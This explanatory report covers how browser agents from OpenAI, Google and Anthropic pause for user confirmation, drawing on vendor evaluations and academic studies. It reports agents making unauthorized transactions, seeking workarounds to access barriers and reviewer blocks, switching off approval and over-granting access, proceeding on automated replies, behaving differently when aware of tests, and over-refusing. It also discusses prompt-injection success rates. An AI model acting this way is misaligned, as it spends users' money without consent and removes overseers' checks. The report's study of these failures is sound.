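It is unconfirmed whether the desktop app or the Chrome extension pauses when the user looks away. In the desktop app, the user can follow the pages as ChatGPT works, and ChatGPT asks for permission before interacting with a website. For the extension, OpenAI describes confirmations and lists of allowed and blocked sites. It also advises against sending highly sensitive data unless the task requires it and the user is present to review each prompt. This advice relies on the user to stay, so it isn't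 evidence that the software pauses on its own.

OpenAI has retired every product for which it clearly documented watch mode, and its cloud browser now relies on confirmations at particular steps. OpenAI has not explained the change. The reason might be that models have improved, or that few people want to watch a browser work.

### Current rules at Google and Anthropic

Google has two sets of rules, one for people who use Gemini in Chrome and one for developers who build their own agents on its models. Anthropic's rules for Claude in Chrome depend partly on the permission mode the user selects.

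| Step | Gemini in Chrome | Google's computer-use API | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing in | The user permits the password manager to fill in the login | The sample instructions require confirmation | 1Password can fill in the login |
| Opening a bank's website | The user confirms | The sample instructions require confirmation before access to financial records | The user gives permission |
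| Making a purchase | The user takes over | The safety system requires confirmation or blocks the action | Prohibited |
| Creating an account | The user takes over | The safety system stops the agent from doing it alone | Prohibited |

#### Gemini in Chrome

Before a task begins, Gemini shows a plan and the user clicks "Start Task". Google says the user may have to personally finalize a financial transaction, accept terms of service or create an account. Gemini is meant to ask only for the user's confirmation when a step involves messages, web forms, calendar events, changes to the user's data or visits to sites with highly sensitive financial or health information.

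Google hedges these promises, saying that Gemini "may ask" for a takeover and "aims to ask" for confirmation. At launch, it also described purchases more loosely, saying auto browse would either request confirmation or have the user complete the step. 9to5Google reported that the user also had to press the button to publish a post, whereas the help page lists sending communications among the actions for which Gemini seeks confirmation. These accounts are fairly clear that the user takes over for purchases, but less clear about the rule for social media posts.

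Sign-in has a separate permission. Once the user allows Gemini to use Google Password Manager for a site, Gemini can sign in there automatically. Google keeps a list of these sites, and the user can remove one at any time. One permission can cover many later logins, as a persistent session does. Digital Trends' *Gemini Spark can now use Chrome logins and saved passwords* reports that Google has extended this access to Gemini Spark, initially in the United States, so that users do not have to take over at every step.

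#### Google's computer-use API

Developers build their own agents with this API, which lets their programs send requests to Google's models. Each action the model proposes can come with a safety decision that allows it, blocks it or requires confirmation. If confirmation is required, the developer's program should show the user an explanation and wait for an answer. If the user approves, the program performs the action and returns an acknowledgement to Google.

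The confirmation depends on the developer's code. Google receives the program's report that the user agreed, but a program could send that report without asking anyone. Google's sample code prints the explanation and immediately returns "CONTINUE". It is clearly a placeholder, with a comment noting the alternative answer "TERMINATE", but a program that used it unchanged would approve every action that was supposed to wait for a person.

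Google's built-in policies cover payments, messages, new accounts, legal terms, cookie and privacy prompts, and changes to data, with a separate policy for sensitive records. Developers can turn off selected policies, but Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, records a note added in June 2026 that the system may still require confirmation and that programs must still handle such requests.

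Google has no separate policy for logins or CAPTCHAs, but covers both in sample instructions that developers can give the model. Under these instructions, the agent asks before logging in to any account, and prepares purchases but stops before the final click. The CAPTCHA instructions are confusing because they forbid the agent from ever trying to solve one, but also require it to ask the user for confirmation before doing so. If the user says "yes", the model could reasonably conclude either that it may tick the box or that the user will.

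#### Claude in Chrome

Anthropic offers three permission modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before acting. In automatic mode, the default in the newer Cowork side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety and asks only when needed. If its actions keep getting blocked, it goes back to asking about each step. In skip mode, Claude acts without asking, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

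In every mode, Anthropic prohibits Claude from making purchases, creating accounts or handling credit card data. In the original pilot, users could confirm purchases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Launches Claude-for-Chrome Pilot, Warns of Security Risks*. The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude can now open them with the user's permission, for example to read a bank balance.

The rules for entering private information are inconsistent. The permissions guide requires explicit permission before Claude enters potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists entering sensitive information among the actions that need confirmation, but later lists "inputting sensitive data" among prohibited actions. Perhaps Anthropic means that Claude can enter a phone number with permission but can never enter a card number, though it does not clearly specify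 which information is prohibited. Skip mode has a similar inconsistency, since Claude supposedly never pauses but still needs explicit permission for sensitive information.

Anthropic offers a connection to the password manager 1Password, which fills in login details directly. Anthropic states that passwords and one-time codes do not reach Claude. A login completed this way no longer shows that the user was present, as is also the case when an agent reads a code from the user's email.

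### Enforced rules and trained behavior

A sentence such as "the agent asks before paying" can mean that ordinary software stops the agent whenever a fixed condition is met, whatever the model decides. It may also mean that the company trained or instructed the model to ask before paying, in which case the agent stops only if the model recognizes the payment.

According to Parker, Chrome checks the address against a list and requires the user's confirmation before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites. The page's wording does not affect this check, so a prompt injection cannot create an exception. Before a purchase, by contrast, Chrome relies on the agent itself, which "will try to pause". Similarly, OpenAI trained Operator's model to request takeovers and confirmations, while watch mode automatically paused execution on selected sites.

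It is difficult to write a fixed rule for purchases because shops do not label them consistently. A button that charges a saved card might read "Buy now", "Confirm" or just "Continue". Listing every such button on the web would be harder than listing the major banks. Even a list of banks might omit a small regional one, and on that bank's site the agent would again depend on the model's judgment.

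Companies try to cover these gaps with another model that checks the agent's proposed actions. Google's version for Chrome, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each action, not the untrusted page content, so text on a malicious page cannot reach it directly. It rejects actions that do not serve the user's goal. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user. The software ensures that a check takes place, but a model still decides the outcome.

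The critic also cannot replace a check for consent, because it only checks whether an action serves the user's goal. Buying the ticket to Edinburgh serves that goal, so the critic could correctly allow the purchase even if the agent had not asked the user first.

The strongest protection comes from withholding something the agent would need, as password managers withhold passwords. Google's API lets a developer remove clicking from the agent's available actions and add a function the model can call to return control to the user. An agent limited this way may be clumsy, but its developer no longer has to trust it to recognize when not to click.

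Anthropic does not say what enforces Claude's ban on purchases. Its safety measures include training, blocked sites and automatic screening of actions, any of which might contribute. The company also tells users of automatic mode to stay close when a task involves money, and holds them responsible for purchases Claude makes on their behalf. Those warnings would be unnecessary if the ban never failed. Google similarly holds users responsible for unexpected purchases by Gemini. It seems safest to read both companies' purchase rules as intended behavior with some technical support, and to rely on tests to determine how often Claude and Gemini follow them.

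### Constant presence or one approval

The argument for having a person watch throughout is that harm can happen at steps that don't look important. An agent sorting someone's email could copy a private message into the wrong reply or follow an instruction hidden in a newsletter. Requiring approval for important steps works only if the agent recognizes them, and a person who is watching may notice a problem that the agent doesn't ask about. Google calls monitoring the most important protection for people who use auto browse and says its safeguards are not meant to replace it.

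That advice is hard to follow at the volume of tasks Google allows. Subscribers to its most expensive plan can request up to 200 tasks a day, and Gemini can perform more than one at a time. Watching 200 five-minute tasks one after another would take almost 17 hours. Even for one task, a person who has to watch the agent for ten minutes may save no time over doing the work themselves. They may save some effort, which could matter a great deal to someone who finds a mouse difficult to use.

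Approving the decisive step takes the user perhaps half a minute. Comparing a ticket, a date and a price with what they wanted is easier than watching dozens of harmless clicks for an unspecified mistake, and the agent can do the preparation while the user is elsewhere. This makes a strong case for approval in ordinary shopping, where most of the possible loss comes from clicking one order button. Approval is worth less if the agent fails to recognize that button or misdescribes the basket. Having the user place the order, as in Chrome, removes the risk of a misdescribed basket and takes one extra click.

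Email has no single step, like clicking an order button, at which the agent could stop for approval. Reading a message may be enough to expose the agent to an attack, and data can then leak through any link or form. On this view, it made sense for Operator to require confirmation for purchases in general and add watch mode on email and financial sites. The weakness of this approach was that it depended on people continuing to watch.

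Developers can also reduce the need for supervision by limiting what the agent can access. Atlas offered a logged-out mode in which the agent did not use existing cookies and could not enter the user's accounts without specific approval. This mode would be useless for sorting email, but the agent could still compare train fares, and an attacker who took control of it during that task would not have had access to an open inbox.

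## Developers' own tests: how often agents ask before acting

A developer can test whether an agent asks for approval by giving it tasks with a risky step and counting how often it asks first. OpenAI has published such counts since it launched Operator in January 2025. In these tests, its agents asked before almost every purchase but failed to ask before 6% to 9% of risky steps overall. In a harder test from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still sometimes spent money without permission.

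### Operator's first tests

OpenAI first ran Operator's model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and ordered the wrong food item.

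In most of these errors, the model seems to have carried out the request but got one detail wrong. A confirmation helps only if it includes that detail, such as the name of the dish. With only 100 tasks, five serious errors are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

OpenAI then trained the model to ask before it finalized actions that affect the outside world, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, the trained model's average recall for asking was 92%. If that is an average over tasks, the model failed to ask on about 49 of them. OpenAI did not publish results by category, and one could be much worse than the average. For example, 19 categories at 95% and one at 35% would also average 92%.

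OpenAI also stated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but showed no calculation. The figure could not have come directly from the 100 prompts, since a 90% cut in five serious errors would leave half an error. The estimate seems to depend on a very attentive user. If the agent asks before 92% of risky actions, a 90% cut requires the user to catch about 98% of the errors they see. A user who caught half of them would cut the risk by only 46%. This arithmetic treats all risky actions as equally likely to go wrong, but Operator may have asked more reliably where mistakes mattered most. Even if Operator asked before every risky action, the user would have to catch 90% of the errors.

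OpenAI wanted Operator to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, rather than ask before acting. In a test with synthetic examples of these tasks, Operator refused 94% of them.

### Confirmation recall from Operator to GPT-5.5

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced Operator's original model, based on GPT-4o, with one based on its reasoning model o3. OpenAI (2025) repeated the confirmation test and reported 94% recall overall and 100% for financial transactions. The two-point gain is about 12 of the 607 tasks, which could plausibly be due to chance.

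OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, reported a score of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent. It also listed lower scores for both Operator models than OpenAI had reported before. The models were the same, so the test or its scoring had probably changed. The table shows results for models from Operator to GPT-5.5.

| Model | Date of result | Risky actions in general | Financial transactions | High-stakes communication |
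|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| Operator (GPT-4o), new score | July 2025 | 90.8% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3), new score | July 2025 | 92.1% | Not reported | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
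| GPT-5.3-Codex | March 2026 | 91% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The March 2026 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and the April result comes from its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The GPT-5.4 card introduced a new version of the test, which OpenAI describes as improved, but OpenAI does not say whether it is harder, so the table cannot show whether agents got better between 2025 and 2026.

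The general figure has stayed between about 91% and 94%. Scoring errors may be part of the reason, since a better model cannot remove them. OpenAI called ChatGPT agent's 91.0% an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were false negatives, apparently cases where the agent had asked but the test didn't register it. If half the failures were of this kind, the true recall would be 95.5%.

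The high scores for purchases and important messages are more encouraging, because a missed handoff can do the most harm at those steps. ChatGPT agent also asked in 100.0% of tests that involved changing permissions, for example on a shared document.

However, ChatGPT agent refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transferring money between accounts, which is lower than the 92% for the GPT-4o Operator and 98% for the o3 version in the same table. When the agent fails to refuse, it may still ask for confirmation, so money doesn't necessarily move without the user's knowledge. OpenAI does not report how often both safeguards failed on the same task.

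OpenAI had previously trained a single confirmation policy into the model, but it trained GPT-5.4 to follow a written policy in the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. OpenAI can now update the rules quickly, and developers who build on the model can adjust them. If a developer loosens the policy, the agent will ask less often, so OpenAI's recall figures may not apply to that developer's product.

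### Unauthorized transactions in GPT-6 Astra's tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test that measures the results of a model's actions, whereas recall tests count how often a model asks before acting. OpenAI placed its models in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. It made the tasks deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task could be completed safely. It then recorded unintended outcomes, such as leaked data, deleted files and transactions the user had not authorized.

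OpenAI ran the test with and without the written confirmation policy. Sol, Terra and Luna are versions of GPT-5.6, the previous generation.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized transactions, no policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorized transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| All unintended outcomes, no policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
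| All unintended outcomes, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Without the policy, all four models have higher rates for transactions than overall, so OpenAI must have calculated the transaction rates over a smaller group of tasks, presumably those in which the model could spend money.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorized transactions. Without the policy, Sol's rate was 38.0% and Astra's was 6.8%. With the policy, which users get by default, Sol's rate was 7.4%, much closer to Terra's 4.6% and Astra's 4.3%. OpenAI gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error, so the small gap between Terra and Astra may be due to chance. Astra's advantage is clearer for unauthorized messages. With the policy, it sent them in 1.4% of cases, compared with 6.6% for Terra and 8.4% for Sol.

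The written policy reduced Sol's unauthorized transactions by about 80% and Astra's by about 37%. This suggests that Astra had already learned much of the caution that Sol showed only with written instructions. The difference matters most to developers who write their own rules, because omitting the policy on these tasks would lead to about five times as many unauthorized transactions with Sol, but only about 1.6 times as many with Astra.

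OpenAI's models ask before 99% or 100% of financial transactions in the confirmation tests but make unauthorized transactions in the workplace test. The confirmation tests may contain mostly recognizable checkouts, while the workplace test includes cases where it is unclear what the user has authorized. For example, an agent might get approval to pay one of two similar invoices and then pay the other. OpenAI does not break down the failures, so it is unclear in how many of them the agent never asked the user. The 4.3% also doesn't estimate how often Astra misspends money in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to cause trouble.

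OpenAI has added appendices to the card since 3 September, but they don't change these figures. One dated 22 September reports reruns of five other alignment tests. Another, dated 29 September, covers dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. OpenAI tested dots on a harder selection of the workplace tasks, with a confirmation policy written for them, and found severe misbehavior in 0.84% of cases. That figure leaves out less serious errors, so it cannot be compared directly with Astra's 3.0%.

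A malicious page can also contain instructions for an agent to act without asking. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 prompt injections on Astra, some aimed at unauthorized payments. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given harmful outcome would succeed, down from 27.0% for Sol. The attacks covered computer use, coding and other tools, so the figure is not specific to purchases.

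### Several handoffs in one task

Even a high recall leaves a noticeable risk when a task needs several confirmations. Suppose the agent buying the train ticket has to send the railway a copy of the user's railcard, pay for the ticket and email the itinerary to a colleague. If it has a 92% chance of asking at each step, and the chances are independent, it will ask at all three with a probability of

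0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 ≈ 0.78.

The agent would therefore miss at least one confirmation in about 22% of such tasks. If a task had ten steps, the chance of the agent asking every time would fall to 43%.

In practice, the chances of a miss at each step are probably linked. If the user writes "just sort everything out", the agent may treat this as permission for all three steps and never ask. If misses always came together, the agent would ask at every step in 92% of tasks and at none in the other 8%. If no task contained more than one miss, it would ask at every step in 76% of tasks. The true figure must be between 76% and 92%, provided that recall at each step really is 92%.

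That condition may well not hold. OpenAI's results suggest recall close to 100% for the payment and perhaps 94% for each of the other two steps. If the steps were independent, the agent would ask at all three in 88% of tasks. But an agent that has just received one approval might also assume the approval covers the next step. If recall dropped to 80% at the second and third steps, the agent would ask at all three in only 59% of tasks.

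In one test of dots, OpenAI changed the conditions of a task partway through, for example by withdrawing permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 runs, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly.

The other test was a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so. Dots committed no severe violations, but sometimes carried information between unrelated tasks or edited a shared document. OpenAI recorded such moderate violations in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. A user who gives an agent a long list of errands may therefore benefit from restating the limits for each one.

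### Login barriers and unanswered requests

OpenAI's recall figures cover confirmations. OpenAI also trained Operator to ask the user to take over, which may be necessary at a login page, but it published no recall figure for those requests. An agent that asks before every purchase could still try to get past a login by itself.

The closest evidence is OpenAI's test of how Astra reacts to barriers in workplace software, such as an "access denied" error. OpenAI wanted the model to respect the barrier and not look for a workaround. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol looked for a workaround in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the additional safeguards in its products. A model could presumably also pass by giving up, so the remaining 81% of Astra's runs may not all be successful handoffs. An agent that tries another route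 whenever a site blocks it is likely to miss some cases where it should hand control to the user.

Astra did better when the barrier was another model. The Auto-review feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, uses a second model to check certain commands and block unsafe ones. OpenAI started each test run just after Auto-review had blocked a command. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by issuing a similar command, and Astra never did. In the updated test of 22 September, Sol's rate was 7.3% and Astra's was still zero.

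Asking also does little good if the agent does not wait for a real answer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI includes the results in its card. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions, but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Its written reasoning sometimes showed that it had recognized the messages as automated. These tasks are far from ordinary shopping, but they show a limit of recall as a measure, because a test that checked only whether the agent asked would still pass an agent that went ahead without a real answer.

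### Unnecessary questions

People would also need to know an agent's precision to judge whether they could tolerate using it, but OpenAI does not report precision for Operator, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. A user cannot tell from a recall of 94% whether the agent will interrupt them twice in an afternoon or 20 times.

For refusals, OpenAI has published how often its agent refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses acceptable ones. In a standard test of ChatGPT requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals in 55% of cases, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. OpenAI had deliberately made it cautious for its first release. On tasks for agents, the o3 version reduced unnecessary refusals from 30% to 13% while refusing all the illicit activities in the test, up from 97%. OpenAI had to measure both to show that the model had become safer and less obstructive. Confirmations may have improved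 in the same way, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

Two later tests come closer to measuring how often agents ask before acting. In one, OpenAI tracked "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" for GPT-5.4 in replayed ChatGPT conversations and grouped it with deceptive behavior. These were ordinary chats, so they are a poor guide to how often an agent would interrupt someone at a checkout.

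The test of Auto-review for dots comes closest to measuring both errors. OpenAI created 30 forbidden actions in each of six categories, including spending money without sufficient approval, and measured how many the reviewing model blocked. It then replayed 5,000 unaltered requests from its employees' use of dots to see how often the reviewer flagged them. The reviewer caught forbidden actions somewhat less reliably when it was unclear whether the user had authorized them. OpenAI could use the same method on an agent's own questions to measure how many extra interruptions come with each gain in recall.

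### Test tasks and ordinary use

OpenAI writes the confirmation rules, trains its models to follow them, chooses the test tasks and scores the results. It could therefore end up testing what its models already do well, even without meaning to. It describes the confirmation tests mainly by category, so outsiders cannot check whether they include awkward cases, such as a free trial that starts charging after a month. However, OpenAI does publish unflattering results, including Sol's 38.0% and ChatGPT agent's decline on refusals.

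None of the recall figures comes from customers' everyday use, but OpenAI did test Astra by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees, with another model simulating the software's responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of Astra's runs (about 0.06%) and 73 of Sol's. In one Astra run, the user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing code checks. Without asking, Astra switched off approval for each action, gave the helper more access than it needed and scheduled it to run. Such a mistake matters more than a single missed confirmation because it also removes later confirmations. These results describe engineers' coding tasks, and OpenAI cautions against using the flagged share as a direct measure of safety outside the company.

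Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. In the coding replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, so awareness does not seem to explain its lead there. In tests of deception and sabotage, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found awareness in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest effort. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence either way. If an agent is more careful to ask when it suspects a test, its measured recall will be higher than its recall at a real shop.

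OpenAI's figures also don't apply to Claude or Gemini in Chrome, which follow different rules. ChatGPT succeeds if it asks before a purchase, but Claude is supposed to refuse the purchase and Gemini is supposed to let the user make it. A fair comparison would give all three the same shopping tasks and count how often each spent money without the user's agreement and how often it interrupted the user unnecessarily.

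## Independent tests: whether agents recognize when a person is needed

Researchers at universities and at Microsoft have studied whether a model about to act on a web page can tell that the step needs a person, which is a narrower problem than the one OpenAI studied. They disagree about whether the model should look for choices that belong to the user, risky actions, or moments when a particular user would step in.

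### Pausing when the user has a choice

*Morae*, a research system that pauses an agent so that the user can choose, began with a field study in which four blind or low-vision people used a browser agent for a week on their own tasks. The agent reported completing 484 tasks but completed only 189 of them correctly. In 182 of the others, the instructions left something open and the agent did not ask. In 107 of these, the request was incomplete or vague, such as a flight request with no date. In the other 75, several options fit the request, such as three flavors of sparkling water at the same lowest price.

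The researchers interviewed the participants and found that in 95% of such situations they had not known there were several options. A sighted person might have seen the other flavors on the screen, but not if they had left a remote browser to work alone.

The researchers built Morae to detect these choices. Suppose a user asks it for the cheapest ticket to Edinburgh on Friday. Before each step, it does the following:

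1. It works out which unfinished actions would reveal the options, such as sorting the trains by price, and does those first. If it paused on an unsorted list, the user would have to answer without the information they need.
2. It generates questions about possible ambiguity and answers them from the request, the page and its earlier actions. Do several tickets share the lowest price? Did the user leave out something the form requires? A single "yes" marks the step as ambiguous. If it can't answer a question, or judges it unimportant, it moves on.
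3. If the step is ambiguous and the agent has recorded enough detail for an informed choice, it pauses. If it lacks the detail, it gathers more. If nothing is ambiguous, it continues.

Morae then creates a short form with the available options, which works with a screen reader.

The researchers tested this method on 256 tasks from the field study. Half required a pause, and the agent had to pause at exactly the step the researchers had marked. Morae and three simpler versions all ran on GPT-4o. The researchers also tested Operator, probably in spring 2025, before OpenAI replaced its original model. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

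| Method | Recall | Precision | Correct pauses in the 128 tasks that required one | Needless pauses in the 128 tasks that required none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to pause when a choice is unclear | 18.6% | 60.0% | 23 | 11 |
| Questions at the first step only | 40.8% | 30.2% | 41 | 69 |
| New questions at every step | 57.9% | 32.6% | 53 | 72 |
| Operator | 59.1% | 58.7% | 65 | 28 |
| Morae's full method | 69.8% | 59.7% | 84 | 49 |

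Most of Morae's advantage over the simpler versions seems to come from looking at the options before asking. The version that asked new questions at every step but did not plan ahead often paused too early.

Morae paused correctly in 19 more tasks than Operator, but it also paused unnecessarily in 21 more. Their overall success rates were nearly the same, at 55.2% for Morae and 53.1% for Operator. Morae therefore suits users who cannot easily see the alternatives, but users who don't mind which option the agent chooses might prefer Operator.

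The comparison probably favors Morae somewhat. Its developers designed its prompts after studying other tasks from the same four people, whereas OpenAI had trained Operator to ask mainly about risky actions. The scoring is also strict, since a pause that comes one step late counts as a miss even if the user could still change the choice.

In a second study, 10 other blind or low-vision people used Morae, Operator and the plain agent on which Morae is based. The tasks involved a shop, a calendar and a document editor. On average, participants completed 5.5 of nine tasks with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the plain agent. With Morae they made about four choices that matched their preferences, and with Operator about three. Morae took 129 seconds a task, compared with 87 for Operator.

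All 10 participants preferred Morae, though the pauses may not be the only reason. Morae also plays sounds as it acts, while Operator streams images of a remote browser, so participants could not check Operator's work with their own screen readers.

### Prompted rules and action guards

The instruction in the table's first row is a prompted rule. The developer describes when to stop, perhaps with a few examples, and the model has to apply that description at every step while working on the task.

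The 18.6% recall is poor, but it comes from one prompt and one OpenAI model from 2024. Newer models may follow such rules better, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's workplace tests.

A developer can also take the decision away from the agent. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a Microsoft research system with an "action guard" that checks every action before it runs. The developer labels each type of action as always, never or possibly irreversible. The guard asks the user to approve actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and automatically allows those that never are, such as scrolling. If an action is possibly irreversible, a second model with its own written instructions decides whether the user needs to approve it.

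Button clicks are in the uncertain group, so whether the agent pauses at a checkout depends almost entirely on the second model. But that model is used only to decide whether an action needs approval, and when it flags a click, the agent cannot continue without that approval.

Magentic-UI handles requests for help separately from its guard, which would not flag an agent that kept searching the wrong page, because each search is harmless. Its lead agent can assign a step to the user much as it assigns steps to other agents. Microsoft instructs it to try the other agents first, then turn to the user if it is stuck, needs clarification or meets a CAPTCHA.

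Microsoft tested the system with GPT-4o and o4-mini in April and May 2025. With GPT-4o, it completed 72.2% of WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. Microsoft removed the user from the system for these tests, so the score measures how well the agents work alone, not how well they recognize when to stop.

### A separate risk classifier

A risk classifier is a model that examines a page and a proposed action and returns a label for the danger. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, created a dataset to train and test such classifiers. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and labeled 4,939 actions. The labels have these meanings:

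- Safe actions have only trivial effects, such as opening a page or typing a review without submitting it.
- Low-risk actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart or logging out.
- High-risk actions have serious or irreversible effects, or affect other people. Examples include sending an email and deleting an account.

In use, the classifier labels each action before the agent performs it. If the risk reaches the level the user chose, the agent pauses, and the user can approve the action, reject it or do it themselves.

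General-purpose models classified actions poorly without extra training. GPT-4o had the highest average accuracy, 57.5%, but caught only 24% to 55% of high-risk actions, depending on the group of websites and whether the model received a screenshot or the page's text. OpenAI's o3 caught 26% to 51%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught 38% to 59%.

GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, caught 56% to 80% of dangerous actions, which is better than the paper's abstract suggests for smaller models. But in one setting it correctly labeled only 6.5% of low-risk actions, so it may have caught so many dangerous ones partly by labeling too many actions dangerous.

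The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 1,982 of the labeled actions. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 80%, and its recall for high-risk actions rose from 20% to 76%. In the earlier example with 50 risky steps, the untrained model would miss 40 and the trained one would miss 12.

The trained model's recall was lower on kinds of websites it had not seen in training. It caught 83% of high-risk actions on sites from its training data and 90% on new sites of familiar kinds, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had kept out of training entirely. A classifier trained on shopping sites may therefore not work as well on a dating site.

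Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% recall too low for financial or legal actions, because one risky action in 20 would go undetected. Their main results do not include precision, so they do not show how often the trained classifier would interrupt someone. The dataset would be a poor basis for estimating that anyway, because more than a fifth of its actions are high-risk, probably a far larger share than in ordinary browsing.

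The researchers describe some false alarms. Models rated clicking a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although it did not necessarily place an order. They also rated intermediate steps in a passport application as high-risk, although only clicking the final "Submit" button committed the applicant. In both cases, the models seem to have judged the action by its subject rather than by what the click would do.

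### Confidence thresholds

WebGuard's users can choose to have the agent stop only at high-risk actions or at low-risk actions as well. The second setting catches more, but it also interrupts the user when the agent adds something to a cart or changes the language.

A numerical score would give finer control. The model estimates the probability *p* that an action is a mistake the user would want to stop, and the software pauses the agent if *p* exceeds a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on what a question costs, what the mistake would cost, and the catch rate. Asking is worthwhile when

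*p* > cost of asking ÷ (catch rate × cost of the mistake).

Suppose a question takes the user half a minute and a wrong train ticket takes an hour to sort out. If the user catches every error when asked, the agent should ask whenever *p*, the probability that it is wrong, is above 0.5/60, or about 0.8%. If the user catches only half the errors, the threshold rises to about 1.7%. For a cookie setting that takes one minute to fix, the agent should ask only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. This calculation leaves out the user's right to decide, which can justify a question even when the agent is almost certainly correct.

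The method works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about eight of every 1,000 actions with a score of 0.8% are mistakes. Checking this takes thousands of labeled actions. Even a low threshold would miss a mistake with a very low score, such as a wrong click on a payment button scored at 0.01%.

*Morae* proposes a graded score for a future version, with a lower threshold for payments than for scrolling, but does not test it. One participant in its user study wanted to see the agent's confidence, and another wanted to choose how often the agent paused. A threshold could help with both, although a displayed score would mislead people if nobody had checked its calibration.

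### Training on examples of stopping

Developers can also train the agent itself to stop. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small Microsoft model trained on automatically generated examples to stop at "critical points", where the next step would need the user's permission. These include using personal information to complete a transaction, sending a message as the user, and doing something that is hard to reverse.

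Microsoft produced the examples with a team of larger models:

1. One model attempts a task on a real website while a supervising model checks each step.
2. The supervisor records whether the agent is about to disclose personal information or do something irreversible.
3. If so, the system disables every action except stopping. The agent then has to explain from the page why it cannot continue.
4. Fara-7B learns from the screenshots, the explanations and the decision to stop.

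Microsoft disabled the other actions instead of inserting a stop command so that the examples would include a reason for stopping. A model that has learned the reason may recognize a critical point on an unfamiliar website. But Fara-7B runs without the supervisor, so if it fails to stop, nothing in the model itself prevents it from clicking.

In November 2025, Microsoft reported a test of Fara-7B on 23 tasks, using copies of popular websites. The model stopped in time on 19. In the other four, it twice marked an email as read, once liked a post as the user had asked, and once published a post without confirmation. Only the unconfirmed post seems likely to upset anyone.

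This test is the developer's own and has only 23 tasks, so the result is compatible with a true rate of about 63% to 93%. Every task had a critical point, so the test could not measure needless stops, and a model that gave up on the first page would have scored 100%. Awadallah and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is small and call for more thorough tests.

Microsoft also warns that Fara-7B may behave unexpectedly after a critical point, because its training examples generally end there. An agent that stops correctly at a payment page could still make mistakes once the user tells it to continue.

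### Learning from when users step in

Fara-7B learned a rule that Microsoft wrote, while the models in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* learned from people's behavior. The paper's dataset, CowCorpus, records 20 people working with a browser agent on 400 tasks, including every time they took control. The researchers tested whether models could predict, step by step, when the user would take over.

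The users took control at 37 of the 251 test steps. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall into one number).

| Model | Interventions predicted, of 37 | False alarms, at the other 214 steps | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 22% | 18% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 32% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16 | 59 | 43% | 21% |
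| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 8 | 8 | 22% | 50% |

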